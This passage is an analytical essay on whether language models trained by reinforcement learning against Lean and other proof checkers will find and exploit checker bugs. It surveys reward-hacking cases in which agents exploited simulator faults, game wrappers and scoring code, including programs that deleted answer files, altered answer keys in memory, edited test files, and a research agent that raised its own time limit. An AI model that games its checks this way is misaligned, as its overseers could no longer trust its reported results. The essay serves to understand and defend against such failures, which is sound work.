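# What simulator bugs exploited by reinforcement learning agents tell us about proof checkers

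## Reinforcement learning, proof checkers and the argument that connects them

Reinforcement learning trains computer programs by trial and error. The program tries something, another program scores the attempt, and training makes high-scoring behavior more likely. If the scoring program has a fault, training can just as easily strengthen behavior that triggers the fault. Researchers have seen this happen in physics simulators and video games since the 1990s. AI companies now use the same method to teach language models to write mathematical proofs. The scoring program in this case is a proof checker, which decides whether a proof follows the rules of logic. Proof checkers also have bugs, and people who work with them disagree about whether models will learn to exploit those bugs as simulated robots exploited errors in physics simulators.

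### A robot that learns to walk

Suppose an engineer wants a four-legged robot to walk and trains its controller in a physics simulator before risking the hardware. *Reinforcement Learning* (Murphy, 2024), an overview of the field, defines the usual terms. The agent is the part that chooses actions, here the controller. The environment is the program that receives those actions and responds to them, here the simulator, which keeps track of the robot's body, the floor and gravity. Many times a second, the controller gets an observation (the angles of the joints, the tilt of the body) and chooses an action (how hard each motor should push). The policy is the rule that determines actions from observations. In current systems it is usually a neural network, and training adjusts the network's numbers.

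The environment also returns a reward, which is just a number. *Principles of Robot Autonomy* (2026), a textbook, describes the cycle that most algorithms share: the agent observes the state of the world, applies an action, observes the next state and the reward, and goes round again. What counts is the total. In Murphy's formulation the goal is to choose a policy π that maximizes

V(π) = E[R(s₀, a₀) + R(s₁, a₁) + … + R(sₙ, aₙ)]

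where s is the state at each step, a is the action, R is the function that computes the reward, and E is an average over everything that chance might bring.

That formula contains no term for walking, so the engineer has to build it into R. *An Introduction to Deep Reinforcement and Imitation Learning* (2025) calls the idea that goals can be written in this form the "reward hypothesis". For a legged robot, *The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution* (Lehman, Clune and colleagues, 2018) suggests an intuitive measure, which is how far the robot walks before it falls. The paper is about evolutionary algorithms, which keep a population of controllers, copy the best scorers with random changes and discard the rest. These work differently from reinforcement learning, but both are optimizers, meaning processes that repeatedly change their outputs to raise a score, and both have similar problems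 with faulty scorers.

### A theorem that a computer can check

A proof assistant is software in which people write proofs and a computer checks them. Lean, Rocq (formerly Coq) and Isabelle are well-known examples. The theorem that the sum of two even numbers is even has a one-line proof on paper: if a = 2k and b = 2m, then a + b = 2(k + m).

In Lean, the user writes the statement in a formal language and then a proof, usually as a series of commands called tactics. One tactic might unpack the assumption that a is even, and another might finish the algebra. The front end, which includes the tactics and the code that reads the user's text, turns this into a proof term, a formal object that contains every step. For the even numbers, the proof term in effect takes k and m and returns k + m, along with a derivation of 2k + 2m = 2(k + m) from the laws of arithmetic.

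The proof term then goes to the kernel, the small part of the software that accepts or rejects proofs by the rules of the logic but does not search for them. If a bug in a tactic produces a bad proof term, the kernel should reject it, so most of the software can be large, convenient and somewhat buggy without letting false theorems through. *Type Checking in Lean 4*, a guide to how Lean's kernel works, gives this as the reason for keeping the kernel small and separate. The kernel still needs code to substitute into expressions, work out their types, compute with them, decide when two of them count as equal, and check the definitions of new types.

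A fault in that code can be a soundness bug, which lets the kernel accept a false statement as proved. If the kernel accepts a proof of False, meaning a contradiction, every other statement follows, including that the sum of two even numbers is odd.

### The proof checker as the source of reward

Reinforcement learning can train a language model to write proofs in the same way it trains a robot's controller. The model is the policy, and its observation is the theorem statement. Its action is a whole proof or, in some systems, a single tactic, after which Lean returns what remains to be proved. The environment is Lean plus the harness, the scripts that submit the proof and turn Lean's response into a reward. In the simplest setup, the reward is 1 for an accepted proof and 0 for anything else.

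Companies do train models this way. *Olympiad-Level Formal Mathematical Reasoning with Reinforcement Learning* (Hubert, Mehta and colleagues, 2025) describes AlphaProof, a Google DeepMind system that learned to find proofs with Lean as its environment. AlphaProof reached silver-medal standard at the 2024 International Mathematical Olympiad, according to Nature Asia's *A mathematics medal-worthy AI system* (2025).

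A wrong theorem statement is like a badly chosen score, because the program works correctly but the person who set the task asked for something other than what they wanted. If the checker is unsound, the person can ask for the right thing and still get a wrong report of whether it happened, as with a broken physics engine.

Suppose someone formalizing the even-number theorem types a + a instead of a + b. The new statement is true, its proof is trivial, and the kernel correctly accepts it. Similarly, a very tall robot can cover some distance by toppling over, and the simulator correctly measures how far it went. Lehman and colleagues classify such cases as "misspecified fitness functions", separate from "unintended debugging", where evolution exploits bugs in the simulation. *AI Finds A Way* (Dharna, Lu and colleagues, 2026), a sequel that also covers reinforcement learning and language models,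 makes a similar division. In The Lean Language Reference's *Validating a Lean Proof*, Lean's developers tell users to separate the question of whether a theorem has a valid proof from what its statement means.

Rute (2025), in *A better Lean checker*, shows that a short declaration placed before a theorem can make the plus sign stand for multiplication, after which Lean accepts "1 + 0 = 0". The kernel is correct to accept this, since one times zero is zero, but someone who reads only the theorem would believe something false.

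### The argument in steps

The case for expecting trouble runs by analogy from simulators to proof checkers:

1. Optimizers exploit any reachable input that the scorer misjudges.
2. Proof checkers are programs that misjudge some inputs.
3. Training a model on a proof checker's verdicts is optimization against that checker.
4. So trained models will find the inputs that proof checkers misjudge.

There is plenty of evidence for the opening claim, but it is one-sided. Dharna and colleagues call models that learn by reinforcement "exceptionally prone" to gaming objectives and breaking the constraints that developers meant to impose. According to Lehman and colleagues, this happens because exploiting a loophole is often simpler than doing the task. But both papers collect anecdotes. Lehman and colleagues asked evolutionary computation researchers for surprising stories and picked 32 from about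 90 submissions. This method leaves out bugs that sat in a simulator for years without optimizers finding them. The evidence therefore doesn't support "any reachable input", and "many" would be safer.

At least one proof checker, Lean, is known to have misjudged some inputs. In July 2026 its developers released version 4.32.2 (The Lean Language Reference, *Lean 4.32.2*, 2026) to fix a kernel bug that could let a malicious metaprogram, meaning code that runs inside Lean and builds proofs directly, get a proof of False accepted. The claim about training is also hard to dispute, because a model that earns reward when Lean accepts its proof is under pressure to produce whatever Lean accepts.

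The argument's weakness is that the word "reachable" appears in step 1 but is gone by step 4. A checker can have a fault that no training run would ever come across. In that case the fault and the optimization are both real, but the fault is never exploited.

### The exchange of May 2025

The argument took shape on Lean's public forum after the Chinese company DeepSeek released DeepSeek-Prover-V2, a model for writing Lean proofs, at the end of April 2025. Forum members soon noticed that a few of its published proofs were invalid and had passed DeepSeek's checks because of a bug in Lean's front end. Thomas Zhu, who helped track down the bug, remarked in Andy Jiang's thread *DeepSeek-Prover V2* (2025) that reward cheating in reinforcement learning "happens all the time". On 5 May GasStationManager, the pseudonymous member who wrote the checking tool SafeVerify, argued more generally in *DeepSeek-Prover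 V2 TODO List* (2025) that a model will use any exploit it comes across while exploring, and that this is standard for models that learn by reinforcement.

Jason Rute, a machine learning researcher who had started that thread, was worried too. He explained in *A better Lean checker* that by "reward hacking" he meant that millions of more or less random attempts can hit on a bug, and the model then learns to repeat whatever worked. He did not mean that the AI had a devious plan.

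GasStationManager (2025) gave the fullest statement of the argument on 10 May, in *A more robust RL pipeline?*. As far as GasStationManager could tell, the recent prover models all took their reward directly from the proof checker. That is fine if the checker is perfect. If it has a flaw, enough exploration will find it, and the model will exploit it to raise the number of theorems it has "proved". Developers would patch one bug and training would uncover the next, leaving them in "a constant arms race".

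Rute replied in GasStationManager's thread within fifteen minutes. "I question this idea that we will always get bugs," he wrote. He argued that proper checking would leave only a small amount of heavily inspected code that a bad proof could exploit. Developers could add other checkers, occasionally translate proofs into other logical systems, and formally verify the kernel itself. He thought DeepSeek had trusted the front end too much, and that Lean's tool for rechecking proofs lacked two fairly ordinary functions: checking which axioms a proof used and comparing the proved statement with the original. When the bug made Lean silently drop a theorem, the kernel reported no errors only because it had never received the theorem. With good standards in place, Rute expected little further trouble, barring a really ingenious exploit such as a true kernel bug.

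The next day, GasStationManager agreed that trusting only the kernel and the standard axioms might be enough for now, but raised two concerns. Some users also need to trust other components, for instance the compiler, if they want guarantees about programs that actually run. And the training setups reward models for breaking the checker without alerting anyone when they succeed. Rute called both concerns fair and added that formal verification can't be the only check, since most things can't be formally verified.

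Much of what Rute asked for now exists. *Lean4Lean* (Carneiro, 2024) presents a second complete checker for Lean, written in Lean as part of an effort to verify the kernel. By October 2025, Lean's developers were building an official verifier similar to SafeVerify, as Rute (2025) noted in *FRO's new verifier*. Another tool, Comparator, now compares an untrusted proof with a trusted statement. According to its description on Reservoir, Lean's package index, a theorem it accepts has the same statement as the trusted version, uses only permitted axioms and has passed the kernel. This guarantee depends on several assumptions, including that the kernel is correct. The bug of July 2026 broke that assumption, and an attacker could exploit it even when the user ran Comparator. Rute had allowed for this exception. His reply still describes a good way to remove most of the faults that a model could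 reach, but it is a weaker reason to expect none.

### Where the analogy may fail

The simulated robot and the proof-writing model differ in three respects that bear on which faults an optimizer can reach.

Input structure means which inputs the scorer accepts and how it handles strange ones. A simulator will take almost any combination of motor forces and compute a result, even for violent twitching that its designers never tested, so a slightly odd gait gets a slightly different distance. A kernel accepts only proof terms that obey exact rules, and it normally responds to a slightly damaged one with an error. In *Can you hear the shape of a Lean soundness bug*, a LessWrong post about a bet on this question, one of the two authors adds that Comparator passes proofs along as a file of plain data, a "narrow, inert channel" that cannot carry running code. The front end lacks the kernel's protection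 because it has to accept ordinary source text, which in Lean may contain programs.

An optimizer's search space is the range of outputs it could produce or, in practice, the much smaller range it is likely to try. Random variation can explore much of what a dozen motors can do. The possible texts of even a one-page proof far outnumber the attempts in any training run, so a language model mostly tries things that its earlier training made probable. Zhu at first thought it very unlikely that a model would cheat by issuing operating system commands from inside a Lean proof, because such tricks do not appear in training data. Alex Meiburg replied in Jiang's thread that the underlying model has certainly seen Lean code that talks to the operating system, and could stumble into using it while trying to calculate a large number. Zhu conceded the point, although Meiburg saw no need to worry until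 a model had done it.

Reward density means how often, and how gradually, the scorer rewards attempts on the way to full success. Distance walked is a dense reward. If a flaw in the simulated physics gives the robot a tiny extra push, the robot scores slightly better, and training can enlarge the push little by little. A proof checker that returns only 1 or 0 gives no partial credit. A proof of the even-number theorem with one step missing scores the same as gibberish, and so does an exploit that has only three of the four unusual ingredients it needs. Once an exploit is complete, however, it gets the full score, and if it works on every theorem, nothing else the model can do will score higher. Rute gave the example of a debugging option in Lean that skips the kernel check. He thought a model that discovered it during training would quickly collapse into using it.

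## Faults that agents exploited in simulators, games and scoring code

In one of the most famous cases of an agent gaming its reward, the agent exploited the scoring rules rather than a bug. Researchers at OpenAI trained it to play CoastRunners, a boat-racing game, and used the in-game score as the reward. They assumed that a high score would mean finishing the race, but players also get points for hitting targets along the course, and the targets reappear after a while. The agent found a lagoon where it could circle and hit the same three targets each time they reappeared. Although it kept catching fire and crashing into other boats, its average score was 20 percent higher than that of human players, according to the OpenAI post that Dharna and colleagues quote.

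CoastRunners counted the points correctly. The researchers mistakenly treated points as a measure of racing performance, which is like formalizing the wrong theorem and then proving it. A case is relevant to faulty proof checkers only if a program produced a result that its own developers would call wrong.

The repair that researchers had to make can help show whether a fault was in the simulator or in the scoring measure. Peter Krcah bred simulated creatures to jump, and at first measured how high a creature's center of gravity got. Some creatures grew into tall, motionless towers. Krcah then measured how far the creature's lowest block rose off the ground. According to Lehman and colleagues, this produced creatures with a heavy head on a long pole, which kicked off, fell head first and swung their one foot into the air. Their scores were nearly ten times better. Krcah had to change the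 measure, not the simulator, because the simulator had correctly calculated how a falling pole moves. The boundary between the two kinds of fault is not always this clear, and Dharna and colleagues call it fuzzy.

### Arithmetic that gave away free energy

Karl Sims's virtual creatures, from 1994, exploited a fault in their simulator. Each creature was a set of connected blocks with a small neural network driving its joints, and evolution shaped both the body and the network. Sims bred some of them to swim fast. The simulator used the Euler method, the simplest way to compute motion, which divides time into short steps and treats velocity and acceleration as constant within each step. This is nearly right for slow movements, but the errors add up for fast ones.

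A weight on a spring shows how. Let x be its position, v its velocity, h the length of a time step and ω a number that is larger the faster the spring vibrates. The Euler method computes the next step as

x′ = x + h·v

v′ = v − h·ω²·x

The energy E of the weight is proportional to v² + ω²x², and for a real frictionless spring it never changes. Putting the new values into that expression gives

E′ = (1 + h²ω²)·E

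So the simulated spring gains energy at every step. If a step lasts a hundredth of a second and ω is 1, the gain per step is 0.01%, which is too small to notice. If ω is 30, or about five vibrations a second, the gain is 9%.

Lehman and colleagues describe a similar effect in simulated swimming creatures, although the equations are more complicated. Some creatures evolved to twitch small body parts very quickly, and the accumulated errors drove them through the water at impossible speeds. Sims also found a bug in the collision code. If a creature knocked the corners of two of its body parts together in a certain way, the simulator threw it into the air. After he patched these faults, the creatures evolved ways of moving that obeyed the laws of physics.

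Nick Cheney's soft robots exploited a shortcut that he and his colleagues had added to save computing time. Their simulator took shorter time steps for robots with many cells, because it treated large bodies as less stable. Evolution reduced the robots to a few cells, which lengthened the steps. The bottom cells could then sink into the ground between steps, before the simulator detected a collision. When it did, it pushed the cells back out with a strong upward force, and the robots moved across the floor by vibrating. Cheney and his colleagues fixed this by increasing the damping on contact with the ground, raising the minimum body size and changing the rule for choosing the time step.

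In 1997, software that Robert Feldt was evolving to stop planes on an aircraft carrier exploited numeric overflow in a simulator. A computer usually stores a number in a fixed amount of memory, and a number that is too large can roll over to zero, like the odometer of an old car. In the simulation, a plane catches a cable attached to two drums, and the software controls how hard the drums brake. A good score required a quick stop with little stress on the plane, the cable and the pilot. Feldt expected the problem to take many generations, but solutions with near-perfect scores appeared almost at once. They braked so violently that the computed force overflowed and sometimes came out as zero, so the simulator recorded no force on the pilot.

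Evolution could presumably improve the swimmers' trick gradually, since twitching slightly faster would make a swimmer slightly quicker. In Feldt's simulation, though, braking too hard only worsened a controller's score until the number overflowed. The controllers found the fault anyway, probably because a random controller can easily brake far too hard. Lehman and colleagues say the episode led to work on using evolution to deliberately search software for bugs, but they don't say how Feldt fixed the simulation.

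William Punch and a group of physicists searched for low-energy arrangements of carbon atoms, using a model that computed the energy of each candidate. The physicists had vetted the model thoroughly, but apparently only on arrangements that a physicist would think of trying. The search put all the atoms at the same point in space. The physicists patched the model to rule this out, but the next search found an arrangement that broke a different physical law, and they ended the collaboration.

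### Hide-and-seek

In *Emergent Tool Use From Multi-Agent Autocurricula*, Baker, Kanitscheider and colleagues (2019) report how much training came before the exploit, which most of these stories leave out. They trained two teams of agents to play hide-and-seek in MuJoCo, a widely used physics engine. At each step, the hiders earned 1 point if all of them were out of sight and lost 1 if a seeker could see any of them. The seekers got the opposite. The agents got no reward for touching the boxes and ramps in the playing area.

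After about 25 million episodes, the hiders began to build shelters out of boxes. After another 75 million, the seekers learned to climb in with ramps, and after 10 million more, the hiders learned to drag the ramps to the edge of the area and lock them there. The researchers expected no further strategies. But after 380 million episodes in total, or some 90 billion time steps, the seekers started to "surf". A seeker would bring a box to a locked ramp, climb onto the box and ride it to the shelter.

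The original paper traces surfing to the movement rule that the researchers had written on top of MuJoCo, the physics simulator. Agents moved by applying a force to themselves, and the rule let them do so even when they weren't touching the ground. An agent that stood on a box and gripped it could therefore push itself along and take the box with it. Dharna and colleagues call this a bug in the simulator, but MuJoCo computed the right motion for those forces. The researchers don't report fixing the rule. The hiders prevented surfing by locking every box before they built a shelter.

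Another trick did depend on the engine's contact physics, which should stop solid objects from passing through one another. The hiders learned to push a ramp into a corner of the playing area at a certain angle, which sent it through the wall and out of the seekers' reach. OpenAI wrote in its post on the project that agents "quite often" exploit the environment or the physics engine in unintended ways. Early versions had no boundaries, and the hiders picked up a wall and ran away behind it indefinitely. The researchers then enclosed the area and added a penalty of 10 points for going too far outside it.

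The paper also has some evidence of agents missing the fault. Baker and colleagues tried seven versions of the game with different amounts of random variation. Box surfing emerged in the three that had randomly placed walls and rooms but not in the other four, although nothing in the paper suggests that the movement rule was different there. Runs that used much less experience for each update never reached the stage before surfing, in which agents lock up the ramps. So whether agents exploited this fault depended on how they trained.

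### A million points in Q*bert

In the arcade game Q*bert, the player hops around a pyramid of platforms and avoids enemies. In *Back to Basics*, Chrabaszcz, Loshchilov and Hutter (2018) used an evolution strategy to train neural networks to play it and seven other Atari games. In each round, the algorithm made 798 randomly altered copies of a network, played the game with each copy, and moved the network toward a weighted average of the 50 best. The only reward was the game's score.

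One network playing Q*bert finished the first level and then jumped from platform to platform, seemingly at random. The game should have moved on to the second level, but the platforms started to blink and the score rose to nearly a million points before time ran out. Lehman and colleagues put the previous record for such systems at about 24,000. Chrabaszcz and colleagues could not explain the bug, and nobody reports having fixed it. The game's original developers, who had worked on a different version, didn't know about it, even though people had been playing Q*bert for decades.

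The exploit was less reliable than it appears from the headline score. Three separate training runs on Q*bert ended with average scores of 263,242, 16,673 and 5,137. The researchers tested each final network on 30 games with slightly different starts, and the network that had found the bug got a low score in 22 of them. Scores of nearly a million points in the other eight would produce about the average it got. Training time also mattered, since no run averaged more than 8,000 at a checkpoint roughly a fifth of the way through training. A rival evolution strategy in the same comparison never averaged more than 12,775.

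Other networks learned to repeatedly lure an enemy off the edge of the pyramid by jumping off next to it. Chrabaszcz and colleagues say the player loses a life each time, but killing the enemy earns enough points to win a life back. If so, this is legal play. Lehman and colleagues say instead that a known bug stops the game from counting the lost life.

During the development of NERO, a game in which players train robots, the robots were supposed to learn to walk around walls. Instead, they evolved a wiggle that exploited a little-known bug in the game engine and let them walk straight up the walls. The developers had to close the loophole.

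### The code around the game

To train agents in a commercial game, researchers have to write a wrapper, the code that passes the agent's actions to the game and sends back observations and rewards. The StarCraft Multi-Agent Challenge does this for the war game StarCraft II, with a separate agent controlling each soldier or vehicle. In early experiments the reward rose, and the researchers thought the agents were learning to fight. Jakob Foerster, who worked on the project, told Dharna and colleagues that when the researchers watched the battles, they saw that the agents had learned to run out of the area in which the wrapper controlled them. StarCraft's built-in computer player then took over and won the battles for them. The researchers changed the boundary code so that the built-in player could no longer step in.

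The fault in this case was in the wrapper that connected StarCraft to the reward, which gave the agents credit for something another program had done. The game itself worked properly, and the reward for winning was sensible.

Wrappers can also wrongly register a task as complete. Martin Klissarov and colleagues trained agents to play NetHack, a dungeon game from 1987, and to find a character called the Oracle several levels down. The code that awarded success checked only which symbol was beside the agent. Their agent succeeded by this measure 40% of the time, an unprecedented rate, without leaving the first level. It hunted for a monster called a yellow mold, killed it and ate it, which made the player's character hallucinate. Hallucination makes monsters change appearance at random, and eventually one beside the agent looked like the Oracle.

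Earlier algorithms had trained in the same environment without finding this fault. Klissarov's agent got part of its reward from a model built on a language model's judgments of progress in NetHack, and the researchers suspected that this made the agent explore more thoroughly. If they are right, earlier agents missed the fault because they explored less, and their clean results were little evidence that the environment was sound.

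A Minecraft agent from OpenAI exploited a similar fault in its reward code. If a player clicks on an item in the recipe book and closes the inventory quickly enough, the item appears in the inventory although the player hasn't made it and can't use it. The code counted it as obtained. The agent learned to collect rewards for these phantom items, and then couldn't make a pickaxe because it had no real crafting table. The problem didn't occur when the researchers started instead from a model trained on the first few minutes of human games. They explained that this model already had a strong habit of crafting things properly.

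### Tests that accept nothing as an answer

Software tests are the scoring programs that most resemble the scripts around a proof assistant. GenProg repairs faulty programs by evolution, making random changes to the code and keeping the versions that pass the most tests. When researchers at MIT Lincoln Laboratory tried it on a broken sorting program, their tests checked whether the numbers in the output were in order. GenProg produced a program that always returned an empty list, which passed because an empty list has no numbers out of order.

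In a related experiment, the score measured how close a program's output came to the correct output, which the researchers had stored in text files. After several generations, many programs suddenly had perfect scores even though they didn't work. One of them had deleted the files, and with nothing left to compare against, the scoring code gave a perfect score to every program in the population. In another project, the researchers limited how much processor time a program could use, and GenProg evolved programs that slept forever, because sleeping uses none. According to Lehman and colleagues, the researchers fixed such problems by changing the score or forbidding certain behavior, and eventually got programs that worked.

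These are real faults, because a sorting test should reject a program that throws the numbers away. The same kind of fault was behind DeepSeek's invalid proofs, where Lean had silently dropped the theorem. In each case the scorer had nothing to examine, so it found no errors and reported success.

In FunSearch, a Google DeepMind system, a language model proposes code that might solve a mathematical problem, another program runs and scores it, and the best attempts become the starting point for new ones. The system found larger cap sets (collections of grid points with no three in a line) than mathematicians had known. But Alex Novikov, one of its developers, told Dharna and colleagues about several exploits. Some programs returned complex numbers to a scorer designed for ordinary ones, or lists of identical entries, which set off special cases in the scoring code. Some altered their inputs.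 One found the correct answer in the computer's memory and changed it to something easier to match.

Novikov thought that scoring a model's code by running it invites more gaming than scoring simpler objects, because code can interfere with the program that runs it. In another example, experiments run by the AI Scientist, a system that does machine learning research with language models, hit a two-hour time limit. The system edited its own script to raise the limit to four hours instead of making the experiments faster.

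### Simulators that are themselves neural networks

David Ha and Jürgen Schmidhuber trained an agent inside a simulator built from two neural networks. One learned to compress images from the video game Doom, and the other learned to predict what would happen next. Together they imitated the game, in which monsters threw fireballs at the player. A small controller practiced in this imitation and was supposed to learn to play the real game.

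In Ha and Schmidhuber's first experiments, a controller was trained inside a neural network that had learned to predict the game Doom from recorded play. The controller found a way of moving that kept the monsters from shooting, and it could make a fireball vanish as it formed by moving in certain ways. This doesn't work in Doom itself. The controller had steered the network into situations unlike any in the recordings, where its predictions were wrong. The controller also had access to the network's internal state, which Ha and Schmidhuber compared to giving a player access to the game engine's memory.

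This case had no faulty line of code to correct, so it is a poor guide to kernels, whose programmers write out the rules explicitly. It is more relevant to systems in which one language model grades another's work. The Rainbow Teaming project, for instance, searched for prompts that would make a chatbot give unsafe answers, and scored each answer with a classifier. The search ended up with strange prompts that led the classifier to label safe answers as unsafe. The researchers switched to a judge that compares answers with one another, which was harder to exploit.

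### Which cases resemble a faulty proof checker

The faults in wrappers and scoring code carry over most easily to proof checkers. A proof checker's harness is the same sort of program, often written quickly for one project, and can contain the same mistakes. The comparison with kernel bugs is weaker. A kernel doesn't approximate motion, so a proof can't accumulate small rounding errors as Sims's swimmers did. The Q*bert bug is a closer match, because ordinary moves in an unusual order put a program with exact rules into a state that its developers hadn't foreseen.

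| Case | What went wrong | Closest counterpart in proof checking |
|---|---|---|
| CoastRunners | The game scored correctly, but points didn't measure racing | A correct proof of the wrong statement |
| Sims's swimmers | Small errors in computed motion added up | None in a kernel |
| Feldt's aircraft | A very large number became zero | A kernel that mishandles very large numbers |
| Q*bert | Permitted moves led to a broken state | A kernel that mishandles an unusual combination of permitted steps |
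| StarCraft II | The wrapper credited agents with another program's wins | A harness that credits a model with a result it didn't prove |
| Empty list, deleted files | The scorer had nothing to check and reported success | A harness that takes silence for acceptance |
| FunSearch | The program being scored could change the answer key | A metaprogram that tampers with the checking process |
| Fireballs in the imitation of Doom | Predictions failed far from the training data | A language model that grades proofs |

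### What the collections can't tell us

Nearly all these cases come from two papers that set out to collect surprises. Lehman and colleagues call theirs a "greatest hits" collection. Dharna and colleagues present 26 anecdotes, 16 of them new and 10 already public. They put out a call for stories in which AI had surprised its creators, especially in ways that might seem unsafe. They also wrote directly to researchers who had told them such stories before, for example over drinks at a conference.

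The collections are also biased in the other direction, because many exploits must have gone unrecorded. Lehman and colleagues point out that researchers who run into an exploit usually fix it, rerun the experiment and publish only the final version. The collections therefore can't show whether exploitation is rarer or more common than they suggest.

These accounts are fairly good evidence that the individual events happened, since many come from the people who did the experiments. The details are less reliable, and they determine whether a case is relevant to faulty checkers. For example, one collection lists both box surfing and the repeated jump in Q*bert as bugs, but the original papers describe box surfing as a consequence of the movement rule and the jump as a worthwhile trade of lives for points.

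Any rate of exploitation depends on what is counted. One option is the share of training runs that exploit some fault. *Back to Basics* provides limited data on this. Its main comparison includes 24 final networks, three for each of eight games, and only one has an average score that suggests it exploited the million-point bug. Lehman and colleagues suggest surveying researchers about how often their systems surprise them. This would give a rough estimate for the whole field, but it would depend on what researchers notice and remember.

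For proof checkers, the share of existing faults that agents exploit during training is more useful than the number of exploits. We can't calculate that share from the number of exploits alone, because nobody knows how many other bugs those eight Atari games contain. Researchers would need a list of faults that people found without agents' help, perhaps from a simulator's bug reports. They would also need records of agents that trained on the versions with those faults, including how long they trained and what actions they could take. They would then have to search the logs for each fault, even in runs with unremarkable scores, since an agent may trigger a bug without gaining much from it. A more controlled approach would be to plant faults in a simulator, make some much harder to trigger than others, and count how many the agents exploit after a fixed amount of training.

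## How trial and error finds a rare exploit and spreads it

The model has to produce an exploit (discovery) before training can reinforce it and make it more common (amplification). Rarity hinders discovery much more than amplification. An exploit may be so rare that the model wouldn't produce it in any realistic amount of training, but if it did, a few dozen updates might be enough to make the exploit its usual behavior.

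### The chance of a first success

Suppose each attempt at a proof has probability p of containing a particular exploit. The chance that one attempt misses it is 1 − p, and the chance that N independent attempts all miss it is (1 − p)^N. So the chance of meeting the exploit at least once is

P = 1 − (1 − p)^N

If the chance p that a single attempt finds the exploit is one in a million, a model that makes a million attempts has about a 63% chance of finding it at least once. If p is one in a trillion, the same million attempts give only about a one in a million chance. A model generally needs around 1/p attempts to have a decent chance.

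In *SimHack*, Deng, Bie and Ponomareva (2026) used reinforcement learning to train small language models on programming problems in 325 separate runs. The models made more than 19.3 million attempts, which took about 9,000 hours of GPU time. In that many attempts, an exploit with a probability of 10⁻⁶ per attempt would turn up about 19 times. At 10⁻¹² per attempt, it would have a one in 52,000 chance of turning up at all, and a billion attempts would only raise that to one in a thousand.

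The formula assumes that p stays constant and that attempts are independent. Neither assumption is quite right, because training changes the model, and a model's attempts at the same theorem tend to be similar. The bigger problem is that nobody knows p for an undiscovered bug.

### Language models don't type at random

Suppose an exploit is 50 tokens long (tokens are the words and pieces of words that language models write in). If a program picked each token at random from a vocabulary of 100,000, the probability p of producing the exploit in one attempt would be 10⁻²⁵⁰, and no feasible amount of computing would find it. But a language model picks each token based on the ones before it. If it gives each correct token a 50% chance, p is about 10⁻¹⁵. If it gives each one a 90% chance, p is about 0.5%. Raising the chance of each token from 50% to 90% therefore makes the whole exploit almost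 6 trillion times as likely.

This is why a model's knowledge of a checker matters so much. If the model's training data included a bug report with a working example, the model might reproduce the bug within a few hundred attempts. A model that can read the kernel's source code can look for a bug instead of finding one by chance. So p depends on the model as well as the bug, and it can differ by many orders of magnitude between two models, or between two versions of the same model.

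*Countdown-Code* (2026) offers some evidence from programming tasks that reinforcement learning can find a rare exploit and spread it. *Wrong the Same Way* (Li, Pandey and Chen, 2026) describes the exploit as editing the file that contained the tests. Of eight off-the-shelf models, only two learned to exploit the reward during reinforcement learning. The researchers then repeated the training with models that had first learned from example solutions, a small fraction of which contained the exploit. These models still almost never exploited the tests when reinforcement learning began, but two of them, Qwen2.5-7B and Qwen3-8B, went on to do so in 80 to 90% of their attempts. A third, Llama3.1-8B, stayed near zero.

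A measured rate near zero is therefore not very reassuring. A test of a thousand attempts can't distinguish a rate of 10⁻⁵ from a rate of 10⁻¹², although a training run could easily find an exploit at the first rate but not at the second.

Rad, Filom and colleagues (2026) point out in *Rate or Fate?* that reinforcement learning can't help if p is exactly zero. In their mathematical model, training can change the share of existing behaviors but can't create new ones. Language models rarely give anything a probability of exactly zero, but a probability of 10⁻²⁵⁰ makes no practical difference.

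### Rewards that lead toward an exploit

The calculation so far assumes that the model has to produce the whole exploit in one attempt, but graded reward can let it learn the exploit in parts. Suppose an exploit needs four unusual ingredients, and each has a one in a thousand chance of appearing in an attempt. If the scorer rewards only the complete exploit, p is 10⁻¹². If it also gives a little extra reward for each ingredient, the model finds one after a thousand attempts or so, and training makes the model use it regularly. The model then finds the next after about another thousand attempts. The whole search takes a few thousand attempts, plus the training in between, instead of a trillion.

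Sims's swimming creatures presumably developed their twitch gradually like this. David Silver, who worked on the Go program AlphaGo, describes successful learning similarly. In an interview that Dharna and colleagues quote, he says AlphaGo's training stacked "micro discoveries" on top of one another millions of times.

The reward in Go is yes-or-no, since a player either wins or loses. AlphaGo's training could still reward small improvements because the program played against itself and won about half its games. Playing slightly better meant winning slightly more often. Similarly, a model that proves a theorem in half of its attempts will succeed more often if it improves slightly. But an incomplete exploit never passes the proof checker, so partial progress toward a working one earns no reward.

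The same flatness makes honest proving hard to learn. Developers have tried several ways around this, each of which might also help a model find an exploit.

**Easier problems.** *Leanabell-Prover-V2* (Ji, Liu and colleagues, 2025) had its model try each theorem eight times and trained it only on theorems that it proved one to four times. Seeing both successes and failures helps the model improve at honest proving. It does little to help the model find an exploit in the kernel, because the exploit's ingredients are just as unlikely to appear in the proof of an easy theorem as in that of a hard one.

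**Subgoals.** *LongCat-Flash-Prover* (Meituan LongCat Team, 2026) trained a model to first write a sketch that proves the theorem from several smaller statements, or lemmas, which the model then proves separately. Given 32 attempts per problem on PutnamBench, a set of university competition problems, the model solved 10.4% when it wrote whole proofs with feedback from Lean and 28.9% when it also used sketches. A model could in theory assemble an exploit out of lemmas too, and Lean would accept any harmless lemma that was true. But the reward doesn't favor a lemma that is one step toward a contradiction over any other true lemma, so the model would have to build the exploit deliberately.

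**Error messages.** Ji and colleagues also gave their model Lean's error message after a failed proof and let it try again. They started from a small model that solved 63.1% of MiniF2F, a standard set of competition problems, within 32 attempts per problem. Ordinary reinforcement learning raised this to 65.5%, and training with error messages raised it to 68.4%. With a stronger starting model, ordinary training brought no improvement and training with error messages added one percentage point.

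Error messages seem to me the likeliest of these methods to help with an exploit.

An attempt that fails at its third ingredient can produce a different message from one that fails at its first, even though both earn a reward of zero. A model that reads the message can adjust the attempt and resubmit it, so it can make progress even while its reward stays at zero.

Ji and colleagues tried adding finer rewards for the number of steps in a proof, the use of powerful tactics and how much each step accomplished. The results were 69.2%, 68.0% and 67.2% respectively, against 68.4% for the plain yes-or-no reward. But they gave these extra rewards only to proofs that Lean had accepted, and every failed proof still got the same score, so the experiment doesn't show what would happen if failed proofs earned credit for getting close. Such credit would reward gradual progress toward an honest proof,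 but it would also give the model another score to exploit.

A flat reward protects a checker best against exploits with several unlikely parts, but it doesn't protect against an exploit that is easy to hit by accident, as numeric overflow was in Feldt's simulation.

### What one success in sixteen is worth

Once an exploit has earned a reward, its spread depends on the training method. A common one is group relative policy optimization (GRPO). The model makes a group of G attempts at the same problem, and training compares their rewards. Bay and Yearick (2026), in *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number*, give 8 and 16 as the conventional group sizes. Each attempt gets an advantage, which determines how strongly training pushes the model toward it or away from it:

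A = (R − μ) / σ

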